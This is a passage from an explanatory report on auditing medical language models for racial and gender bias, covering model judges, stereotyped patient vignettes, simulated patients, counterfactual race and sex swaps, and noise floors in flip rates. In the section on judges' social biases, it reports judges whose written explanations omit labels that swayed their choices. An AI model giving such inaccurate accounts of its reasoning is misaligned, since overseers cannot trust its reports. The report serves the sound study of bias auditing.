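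The weaker models improved just as suddenly. With the other prompt styles, GPT-3.5-turbo's precision was between 3% and 9%, close to that of random flagging, since 6% of the responses in the dataset are biased. With Thread of Thought, its sensitivity was 96%. Such a jump in four quite different models could come from a remarkably general effect of the phrase, or from a flaw in the experiment, such as software that misconverted long answers into "yes" or "no", or labels accidentally included in the model's input. The paper contains no evidence of either error, but a replication would need to rule out both.

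The researchers also compared all five styles on the same responses and did not confirm the best one on a separate set. No one appears to have published a replication. Until someone does, a hospital would be unwise to rely on the phrase, although testing it on newly labeled answers would take little effort.

This result also affects the worked example above, because the width of the published confidence intervals suggests that GPT-4o's 58% sensitivity is an average over all five styles. If Thread of Thought caught all 20 biased responses, the other four styles caught only about 9 each, with around 45 false alarms. A reader who distrusts the Thread of Thought result therefore has reason to expect worse performance from GPT-4o than the table shows.

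### Evidence on newer auditors

All four auditors date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. A current model would probably do better, but there is little direct evidence of how much. The closest newer test is the Stanford AIMS Lab's race-based medicine benchmark, which the lab lists as saturated. But that benchmark covers only one kind of bias, while the red-teaming labels also include stereotypes about jobs, families and sex.

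Broader evaluations of current models mostly leave out stereotype detection. The index *InclusionMed* (November 2026) ranks 22 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its organizers chose four of 388 candidate benchmarks and added one of their own. The five benchmarks test diagnosis, replies to clinicians' questions, work in electronic health records, computational research tasks and administration. Judging by their descriptions, none tests whether a model can flag a stereotype.

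Researchers increasingly rely on language models to grade medical text. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that did so, 36 of them from 2025 or 2026. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. Only one study, the MedHELM suite, examined demographic bias. *Beyond Accuracy*, which measured bias in models' explanations, also relied on automated judgments that no clinicians checked.

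MedHELM provides little evidence about whether language models can detect bias, although it is often cited as evidence that model judges can stand in for clinicians. Bedi and colleagues had three models grade medical answers and compared the grades with clinicians' ratings of 56 outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with clinicians at 0.47, with a wide confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69. The clinicians agreed with each other at only 0.43, so matching their ratings is a weak test of a model judge. The ratings also concerned general quality, not bias specifically.

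### When the auditor shares the chatbot's mistakes

An auditor can agree with people on most answers and still miss a particular kind of error every time. Li and colleagues are especially concerned about judges from the same model family as the chatbot they assess. Both may have learned the same false claim from similar training data, in which case the judge does not flag it. Of the 49 studies, 27 used only GPT models as judges. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary agreement statistics cannot distinguish an accurate verdict from a shared error.

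In September 2024, Chang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the prompts from their red-teaming workshop, and the reviewers labeled 29 of its 376 responses biased. GPT-4 had 20 biased responses, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The strongest auditor in the Stanford test therefore also gave some biased answers when asked the same questions. Using a judge from another model family may help, but different companies train on much of the same internet text and medical literature.

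According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), model judges also sometimes misdescribe the answer they are grading or invent flaws in it, and their verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt. One judge for medical education graded leniently until the researchers told it to be stricter. This makes it more plausible that prompt style affects bias audits, though not necessarily by as much as the Thread of Thought result implies.

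### Social biases in the judges themselves

An auditor might also treat an answer differently because of the group it mentions. The best evidence comes from outside medicine, where researchers have tested models that choose the better of two answers.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. They added a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", to the better answer and left the worse one unchanged. They then counted how often a judge that had originally chosen the better answer switched to the worse one.

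| Judge | Switched after a gender statement | Switched after a race statement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.9% | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3% | 21.7% |
| o4-mini | 18.9% | 25.5% |

Models that reason before answering were less affected across the study's 12 biases, most of which concerned features such as length or confident wording. But o4-mini, a reasoning model, did worse than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo on gender and race. The effects were often larger in reward models, which score answers during training. One reward model switched in 55% of cases after a statement about race. Biased reward models are particularly concerning because they can pass their bias on to the models they help train.

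It is unclear how much of this is prejudice. If an answer to a math question begins by stating the writer's race, a judge might mark it down for including something irrelevant, whatever the race. The switching rate does not distinguish prejudice from a penalty for irrelevance.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labeling both answers, for example one as by a Black writer and the other as by a White writer, and then swapping the labels. Any penalty for irrelevant text would apply equally to both. Six judges, including GPT-4o, compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. Gender and ethnicity labels had small and inconsistent effects, with no sign of a general preference.

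This null result suggests that Zhou and colleagues were partly measuring a reaction to the odd sentence. The result is not conclusive, because the two studies tested different models, and Marioriyad and colleagues reported the net change in choices. If a label helped a group in some pairs and hurt it in others, the effects would cancel out in that net figure.

Other labels had a strong effect. On the creative texts, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" changed how often Qwen3-235B chose the first text by 74 percentage points, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 65 points. Labels for the author's age changed these rates by 20 and 29 points, respectively. Irrelevant details can mislead judges in many other ways. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one model to search for such weaknesses in others and found, for example, a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

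A person checking an auditor's work may not find these influences in its explanations, which can leave out a label that changed the model's choices and mention one that made almost no difference. Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned each label. On the creative texts, education came up in 13% of Qwen3-235B's explanations and 1.5% of Claude 3 Haiku's, and age came up in none of the six judges' explanations. When judging factual explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned education 76% of the time and ethnicity 46% of the time, although swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

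## Stereotypes that show only when many outputs are compared

An auditor that reads one answer at a time cannot flag a stereotype that appears only across many outputs. For example, women and people of African ancestry have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. One case about a Black woman is therefore realistic, but a thousand cases in which nearly all the patients are Black badly misrepresent who gets the disease.

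To find these stereotypes, researchers either collect many outputs and compare the totals with real-world figures, or produce two outputs that should match and look for differences.

### A thousand patients with the same disease

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, ran an experiment that later studies have copied. They asked GPT-4 for patient vignettes like those medical teachers use, for 18 conditions, including COVID-19, colon cancer, HIV, lupus and multiple sclerosis. For each condition, they ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each and compared the race and gender of the 1,000 resulting patients with published US figures.

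Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. A rough calculation shows how unrealistic the share of Black patients is. Black people make up about 13% of the US population, so if sarcoidosis were three times as common among them as among everyone else, they would account for about 31% of patients. For them to account for 96.6%, the disease would have to be about 190 times as common.

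GPT-4 exaggerated gender differences too. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are more common in women, but when GPT-4 specified a gender, it made 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of the multiple sclerosis patients women. For conditions that affect both sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote about men too often. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

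Two changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference. When asked to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

### Newer models that reason before answering

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before they answer. It again used 18 conditions, ten prompts and 100 runs per prompt, which gave 36,000 vignettes across the two models. This time every prompt specified a US population.

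For each condition, the researchers subtracted a group's published share of US patients from its share of the model's patients. If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% in US studies, the result would be +20 percentage points. The table gives the median across the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
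| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The median for Black patients had been +15 with GPT-4. Docking and colleagues also counted the conditions in which a model missed the real figure by more than 20 points:

| Model | Conditions with a large error for at least one race | Conditions with a large error for gender |
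|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Reasoning therefore did not fix the problem, and the racial distortion may have grown. The comparison with GPT-4 is only approximate, because Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's results from the earlier paper rather than rerunning the model with their own prompts.

In a sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning justified the choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without giving any figures. Such statements can be true, but the model seems to go wrong by treating them as a reason to put the patient in that group almost every time. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may even amplify the stereotype by bringing it up explicitly, though 20 vignettes are too few to establish that.

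They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that models may describe a typical patient when asked for a single case. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most common kind of patient will describe a woman every time. This could explain much of the gender result, but not why both models described too many Black patients with essential hypertension, a condition so widespread that most Americans who have it are not Black. In that case, the models seem to have described the group with the higher risk more often than the group with the most patients.

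More recent models have the same problem. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 3 on ten of the original conditions, with 100 cases per condition from each model. They instructed the models to follow the real US distributions and to avoid stereotypes, but the racial distribution of the cases still differed significantly from the real one for every model and condition (50 combinations). GPT-4.1 was closest on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest.

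The instruction may have failed partly because it is hard to follow. A model that writes one patient case per request has no access to the other 99, so it can match a distribution only by choosing at random with the right odds. Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model the cases it has already written. A medical school could also have ordinary software draw each patient's race and sex from real figures and have the model write the rest of the case.

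### Training text and real prevalence

One likely cause is that training text does not mention groups and diseases together in proportion to real cases. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) introduced a way to measure this. It analyzed how strongly common training datasets associate particular diseases with particular races and genders, then compared those associations with GPT-4's vignettes and with actual US prevalence. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) studied the same gap between training text and real prevalence.

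The gap could arise in the following way. Suppose 1,000 documents discuss a disease, and only 100 mention a patient's race. Writers tend to mention race when they think it matters, so 80 of those 100 documents might be about Black patients, even if Black people are 31% of patients with the disease. A model trained on these documents would associate the disease with Black patients far too strongly. If it then wrote about a Black patient 97% of the time, the documents would explain the rise from 31% to 80%, and something in the model or the prompt would explain the rise from 80% to 97%.

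Developers rarely disclose their training data, so finding the same skew in public datasets and in a model's output makes training text a plausible cause but doesn't rule out others.

### AI patients for training clinicians

Models also play patients in conversation so that trainees can practice. *The Average Patient* (2026) describes a randomized study of more than ninety novice counselors in which this practice improved their measured skills. But trainees may also pick up the distortions in how models portray patients. The usual benchmarks would not reveal these distortions, because they measure whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater and do not compare the simulated answers with those of real people.

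Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, made that comparison for depression. Keough tested four inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. Each model answered standard questionnaires as a person with a given race, gender identity, income level and relationship status. Each of the 120 combinations of these traits appeared both as a clinician's intake record and as a first-person description. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 28,800 responses. Keough compared the depression scores, which run from 0 to 24, with those from a large US health survey.

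The simulated patients made clinical sense individually, but far too many of them were depressed. A diagnosis of major depression requires either low mood or a loss of interest, and only 2.7% of the patients with elevated scores lacked both, compared with the 10.4% expected by chance. However, about 18% of all the simulated patients reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of US adults.

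The next table compares average scores for some of the groups. The simulated averages combine all four models and leave out transgender personas because the survey has no comparable figures for them.

| Group | Real average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 |

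The models distorted income and race gaps in opposite directions. They more than doubled the real gap between low and high incomes, from 2.0 points to about 4.8. Part of this increase comes from the study's design, because the low-income descriptions also mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The real gap is 3.3 points when the low-income group includes only people on Medicaid, who average 5.52. Two of the four models narrowed the small real gap between Black and White people, and the other two flattened or reversed it. An evaluator who looked only for exaggerated racial differences would have missed this error.

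These results depend partly on the choice of comparison group. People who go for a psychiatric assessment are usually more depressed than the average adult, so a model might reasonably give them higher scores. Keough found that the simulated scores were too high compared with every general-population figure tested, but too low compared with a group of patients entering treatment with severe symptoms. Depression has also become more common since the 2005 to 2018 surveys that Keough used. Using figures from 2021 to 2023 reduces the overestimates by roughly one point but does not eliminate any of them. The gaps between groups are more reliable evidence than the overall level, because anything that raises all the scores equally leaves the gaps unchanged.

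*AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) audited 4,320 simulated conversations in which a clinician decides whether a patient might benefit from medication to prevent HIV. Anal sex came up in 100% of the cases about gay men, 83% of those about bisexual men and 3% of those about heterosexual men. Each of these patients is believable, but a trainee who practices on them might never learn to ask a heterosexual man about a risk he actually has.

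The same audit shows that totals can also hide bias. The model gave female characters higher alcohol use when it wrote background scripts, but portrayed women as drinking less when it then played patients live. The two errors canceled out in the full simulation, so the researchers could find them only by testing each stage separately.

### Paired cases and care records

Comparing totals requires reliable figures for the real population. Comparing pairs does not, because each output serves as the standard for the other.

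Zack and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers to 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race or gender. One case described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, and the correct diagnosis was mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked it first every time for White men and women, but 84% of the time for Black men and 64% of the time for Hispanic and Asian men. In the remaining runs, it ranked gonorrhea of the throat first. A doctor who saw one of those lists would have little reason to suspect a stereotype, since gonorrhea is a reasonable possibility for any sexually active patient.

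The bias sometimes ran in an unexpected direction. When GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 whether a patient was exaggerating pain, White men scored highest, at 3.84, and Black men scored 2.76. GPT-4 did not do consistently worse for any one group across the 19 cases, so averaging the cases could have hidden the differences within each one.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied the method to real descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in a London local authority. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each description for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else changed. The study excluded texts that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentence lengths no longer matched. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256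 about men.

Four models then summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, while BART and T5, both from 2019, served as a baseline. Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment and how often they used individual words and words from themes such as physical and mental health.

| Model | Differences between summaries for men and women |
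|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | No significant differences in sentiment, themes or word counts |
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | The largest differences of the four models |
| BART and T5 | Some differences in sentiment and word choice |

Gemma's summaries for men were more negative than those for women because they said more about men's physical and mental health problems and described them more directly, while the summaries for women more often downplayed their needs. Local authorities allocate care according to need, so the more positive summary could leave a woman with less help than a man in the same situation. Comparing the summaries by sentiment alone would wrongly suggest that the bias was against men.

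Llama 3's null result matters as much as Gemma's failure because the two models are similar in size and age. A care service could therefore reduce this bias by testing both models and choosing the less biased one. Llama 3's outputs could still contain subtler differences that word counts and sentiment scores miss. Llama 3 had also prepared the texts, so repeating the study with another model for that step would make the comparison cleaner.

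Rickman also had to check the measuring tools for bias. One of the three sentiment models considered gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions of the original, unsummarized records, so Rickman dropped it. Otherwise, Rickman might have mistaken that model's bias for bias in the summaries.

### Replies to users with different names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) studied whether OpenAI's models answer people differently because of their names. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers replayed the opening messages of real chats while changing only the stored name, then had GPT-4o judge whether the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype.

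In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean either early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user was called Anthony, but only about half the time when the user was called Ashley. Neither kind of reply is biased on its own, and neither user would have noticed anything wrong.

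Random variation complicates the scoring. Suppose that men and women both had a 50% chance of getting engineering projects. In a quarter of pairs, the woman would get education and the man engineering purely by chance, and a judge might call that a stereotype. But the opposite would happen equally often. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

Harmful-stereotype score = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

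With equal chances, the score is 25% − 25% = 0. With Anthony's and Ashley's rates, it is about 47.5% − 2.5% = 45%.

When the researchers told GPT-4o, the judge, which reply went to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did the same after they swapped the group labels, though both verdicts could not be right. They fixed this by withholding the group labels and asking which reply, if either, would be the stereotypical one for a woman or a man. They also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

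The scores were low overall. For GPT-4o-mini, the average harmful gender stereotype score was a fraction of 1% in each of nine areas of use, including health. Rates were highest for open-ended writing, especially requests for a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst of the six models, with rates of up to roughly 2% for stories. The researchers found no significant differences by name in the quality of the replies, such as their accuracy or clarity.

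These rates are only as reliable as the judge, so Eloundou and colleagues compared its ratings with those of crowd workers. The table shows how closely the ratings correlated (1 is a perfect match) and how often they agreed on the direction of the stereotype. It also includes two judges from other companies.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 (90%) | 0.82 (87%) | 0.85 (88%) |
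| Asian and White | 0.75 (68%) | 0.77 (68%) | 0.77 (62%) |
| Black and White | 0.67 (74%) | 0.66 (46%) | 0.59 (44%) |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 (42%) | 0.69 (58%) | 0.34 (42%) |

All three judges came close to people's ratings for gender. They did less well for race, and GPT-4o did worst on stereotypes about Hispanic users, so the gender rates are more reliable than any of the racial ones. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other model families did not agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did. This is true overall, but Llama 3.1 405B did much better than GPT-4o on the Hispanic comparison. The gender test used only 50 pairs of replies, and the crowd's average opinion may be wrong.

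The study also reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better replies, greatly reduced harmful stereotypes. This result concerns what the models write, not how well they recognize stereotypes in other texts. Because the study changes only the name, it misses any bias triggered by how people write or what they ask about.

### What a clinician reading one note lacks

All these methods need many outputs, which a clinician rarely has. The smaller the distortion, the more outputs it takes to find. Suppose that 30% of patients with a disease belong to some group, but a model puts that group in 45% of the vignettes it writes. A standard test would need about 80 vignettes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4o rated GPT-4o-mini's replies as simpler for the user with a woman's name in about 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.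 Detecting a gap that small takes about 2,200 pairs.

A hospital that collected enough outputs would still need something to compare them with. Its own patients may differ from the national population, so an unusual share of Black patients in its AI-written notes could reflect the neighborhood. For some groups, suitable national figures don't exist. Keough had none for transgender or multiracial adults, and Docking and colleagues' categories left out Native American patients. Even when a comparison reveals a distortion, such as 97 of 100 sarcoidosis patients being Black when 31 should be, nobody can tell which 66 outputs are wrong.

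Clinicians can compare outputs themselves by changing the patient's sex or race in the prompt and running it again, but the answer may change by chance. In Keough's audit, a third of the simulated patients moved to a different severity category when the same model answered the same prompt twice, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the patient's group caused the change.

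## Tests that change only the patient's race or sex

A changed answer is easy to misread, even when researchers run thousands of tests. Two counterfactual audits from autumn 2026 reached very different results. In one, adding a label with the patient's race and sex changed a fifth of models' answers to medical exam questions. The other found no reliable disadvantage for any group in how models assessed and treated pain. Much of the difference comes from how the tests were designed and whether the researchers checked how often models change their answers when the patient's race and sex stay the same.

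### One pain case, eight patients

In the pain audit, Young and Matthews asked models to act as emergency physicians. One case describes a 38-year-old with signs of a kidney stone: sudden pain in the left side, vomiting and blood in the urine. The patient is pacing and grimacing. The model rates the pain from 0 to 10 and chooses no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.

The researchers changed only the line that identifies the patient. In one condition, it stated race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", with eight versions covering White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. In the other, it gave only an age and a name, such as Jamal Washington or Emily Walsh. The researchers compared each answer with the answer for a White man. Models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers also matched the random seed, a number that fixes those choices,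 where the software allowed it.

Small details in a case can make such a test useless. A pilot version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. The pilot showed almost no differences between groups, but only because the models were hardly judging the pain. Young and Matthews then replaced the ratings with descriptions of the patient's behavior.

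### A fifth of answers, or none of 1,386 comparisons

| | *Beyond Accuracy* | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 150 medical exam questions | 6 new pain cases and 50 older ones written by clinicians |
| Models | 6 | 17, in 24 configurations (for example, with reasoning on or off) |
| Change to the text | A new opening that gives age, race and sex | One patient's identity replaced by another's |
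| Compared with | The question without the new opening | The same case about a White man |
| Noise floor | Not reported | Reported for every configuration |
| Main result | 1,097 of 5,400 answers changed (20.3%) | None of 1,386 differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons |

The 20.3% in *Beyond Accuracy* does not isolate the effect of race or sex, because the new opening could change an answer for other reasons. The opening usually gave the patient's age as 45, which sometimes contradicted the case. In a question about a woman with double vision, the version for a White man began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". Another question with an added opening was about the statistics of a lymphoma study and had no individual patient.

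In the double vision case, the medical model MedGemma 27B had originally mentioned that the patient was a young adult. With the new openings, it changed its answer for four of the six patients. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to look for stereotypes, flagged the explanations for two of the four, a White man and a Black woman, as linking a tumor to their demographics. It did not flag the other two, a White woman and a Hispanic woman, although MedGemma had switched to the same answer for them. The contradictory age could explain the switches at least as well as a stereotype could.

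GPT-4o mini raised 3,128 flags, which is 58% of the comparisons and almost three times the number of changed answers. By contrast, the health equity experts in Google's study reported bias in 12.6% of answers to questions chosen to provoke it. The studies tested different models, but the size of the gap is a reason to doubt the flags. No clinician checked them, and GPT-4o mini was one of the six models tested, so some of the explanations it judged were its own.

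The categories don't help much in interpreting the flags. GPT-4o mini's flags included 1,932 labeled "Other", which doesn't identify the kind of stereotype. The largest named category, with 514 flags, was for links between a group and a disease, and some of those links may be medically sound. The researchers reasonably recommend using the flags to decide what clinicians should review, but the number of flags is not an estimate of how common stereotypes are.

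The answer-change rates are also hard to reconcile. The rates for individual models range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B, with an average of 36.0%. Since every model answered the same questions, that average should match the paper's overall rate of 20.3%. The paper may calculate the two figures differently, but it does not explain how.

Young and Matthews have firmer evidence for their null result, at least for pain ratings. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 average differences in rating were statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of a quarter point. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, because it rules out, for these models and cases, an average gap as large as the half point that Hoffman and colleagues found among medical trainees who held more false beliefs about race.

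The opioid results are less certain. The researchers confirmed that most differences were within 10 percentage points, but they could not do so for 9 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid, or for 16 of the 238 in how often they recommended a high dose. Using only the six new cases, they could not rule out gaps of about 20 points. More than half of the configurations tested on the clinician-written cases also offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often.

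Six differences remained significant when the researchers corrected separately within each configuration and outcome, and all six favored Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Young and Matthews suggest that alignment training may teach models to take extra care when a prompt states a patient's race, but they did not test this. They also cite a preregistered audit that used names in hiring, lending and triage decisions and also found no planned difference that remained significant after correction.

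The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. The Gemma figure rose to 31% when another provider ran the same model at higher numerical precision. The clinician who wrote the cases always preferred the low dose, but a higher dose can be right for some patients, so these rates don't show which model would give better care. Because the rates varied with both the model and how it was run, a hospital should audit the exact configuration it uses.

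The models in the audit gave short answers in a fixed format, which may hide bias that would appear in a longer note. Llama 3.2 3B gave every patient the same pain rating within each of the six new cases, so its perfect equality on those cases is weak evidence of how it would treat people in practice.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change their decisions when the prompt stays the same. In one case, about a patient with signs of heart damage, a model recommended intensive care on one run but not on the next.

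Researchers gave 16 invented cases to a model that took each patient through triage, tests, treatment and documentation, and ran each case ten times. For each of six yes-or-no decisions, they compared every pair of runs of the same case. The decisions of the main model, which its software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, a noise floor of 8.7%. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 mini. Both of these models are small, so size does not explain the difference.

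The floor also depends on the decision. For the main model it was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers gave no criteria for when to advise caution, so the model may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the answer was the same all ten times.

Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer gave the same answer each time a prompt was repeated, but a model on a commercial service still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. A hospital that uses a higher temperature also needs to know how often answers to the same prompt differ at that temperature.

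The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes when the patient's group changes. Suppose that a model recommends an opioid with probability *p* for a White man and *q* for a Black man. Two runs for the White man will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs for the Black man with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the flip rate between the two men is then:

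Expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (*p* − *q*)²

If *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%, the floors are 48% and 50%, which average 49%. The expected flip rate is 49% + 1% = 50%. A 10-percentage-point gap in treatment therefore raises the flip rate by only one percentage point, and a researcher could easily mistake serious bias for noise.

The direction of the flips is much more informative. Out of 100 pairs, about 30 would give an opioid only to the White man and about 20 only to the Black man. With no bias, the two numbers should be about equal. A standard paired test would need around 390 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this imbalance. Detecting the rise from 49% to 50% would take about 39,000 pairs for each of the two rates.

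The next table applies the formula to the 20.3% from *Beyond Accuracy*, using three of the published noise floors. The last column gives the typical gap in probability that would produce the excess.

| If the noise floor were | Excess flips | Implied gap between patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 17.8 points | 42 points |
| 8.7% | 11.6 points | 34 points |
| 23.7% | None | Cannot tell |

These are illustrations rather than estimates, because the floors come from different models and the exam questions had more than two possible answers. The models in *Beyond Accuracy* ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of their answers probably changed at random. The researchers also compared all six versions of a question with a single original answer, so if that answer was atypical by chance, it could produce six apparent changes.

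A flip rate must clearly exceed the noise floor for the same model, settings, cases and decision to count as evidence that the change in the text mattered. Before calling that effect bias, a researcher must also rule out other differences in the text, such as a different patient age, and any medical reason for the decision to change. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend rerunning the prompt for both groups, reporting each decision separately, testing the direction of the flips, and stating the settings.

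In the pain audit, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt. For a yes-or-no decision, an excess that small still allows the rate of "yes" answers to differ between groups by about 7 points in individual cases, if some cases favor one group and some the other. Such gaps would cancel out in the study's average differences.

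### Gender swaps in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had already used gender swaps to test how models judge urgency in an emergency department. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston hospital, added invented first names, and changed only the name and gender within each pair. Five models, run at a temperature of zero, assigned each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

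The researchers also ran a "blind" version without the name, age or gender. They meant it to reduce bias, but it also works as a rough noise check, because the two cases in a pair should be identical without those details. The last column of the table divides the number of flips that gave the woman the less urgent rating by the number that gave it to the man, so 1 means no overall preference.

| Model | Flip rate, gender swapped | Flip rate, blind | Flips against women ÷ flips against men |
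|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance, and they conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. That conclusion is weaker for DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super, which changed their answers about as often, or more often, when the prompt gave no gender. The comparison is imperfect because these blind prompts also left out the patient's age, which may make a model less certain. But the only direct noise check covered Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 2 of 499 answers on a second run, and that result is weak evidence of how much the others vary by chance.

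Nemotron-3-Super had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips nearly balanced out. About 1,960 went against women and 2,130 against men, a net difference of 1.8% of all pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had far fewer flips but showed the clearest bias in the study. About 770 of its flips went against women and 360 against men, a net difference of 4.4%. For chest pain, 91 went against women and 10 against men. DeepSeek's flip rate was almost the same as in its blind test, so comparing only those two rates would not have revealed this bias.

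Comparing group totals would not have revealed it either. DeepSeek-V3.1 put women and men into the two most urgent levels at rates 2.4 percentage points apart, within the 5 points the researchers had set as acceptable.

Telling models to ignore demographics left Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate at 11.7%, but raised Mistral-Small-3.2's from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Young and Matthews interpret the increases as greater sensitivity to gender. But they did not rerun identical prompts with this instruction, so the models may simply have become less consistent.

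### Different cues for the same group

A test's result also depends on how the prompt conveys the patient's race or sex. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues: a stated race or gender, a first name, earlier conversations with the user and, for race only, African American Vernacular English. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether someone had treated the user illegally. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

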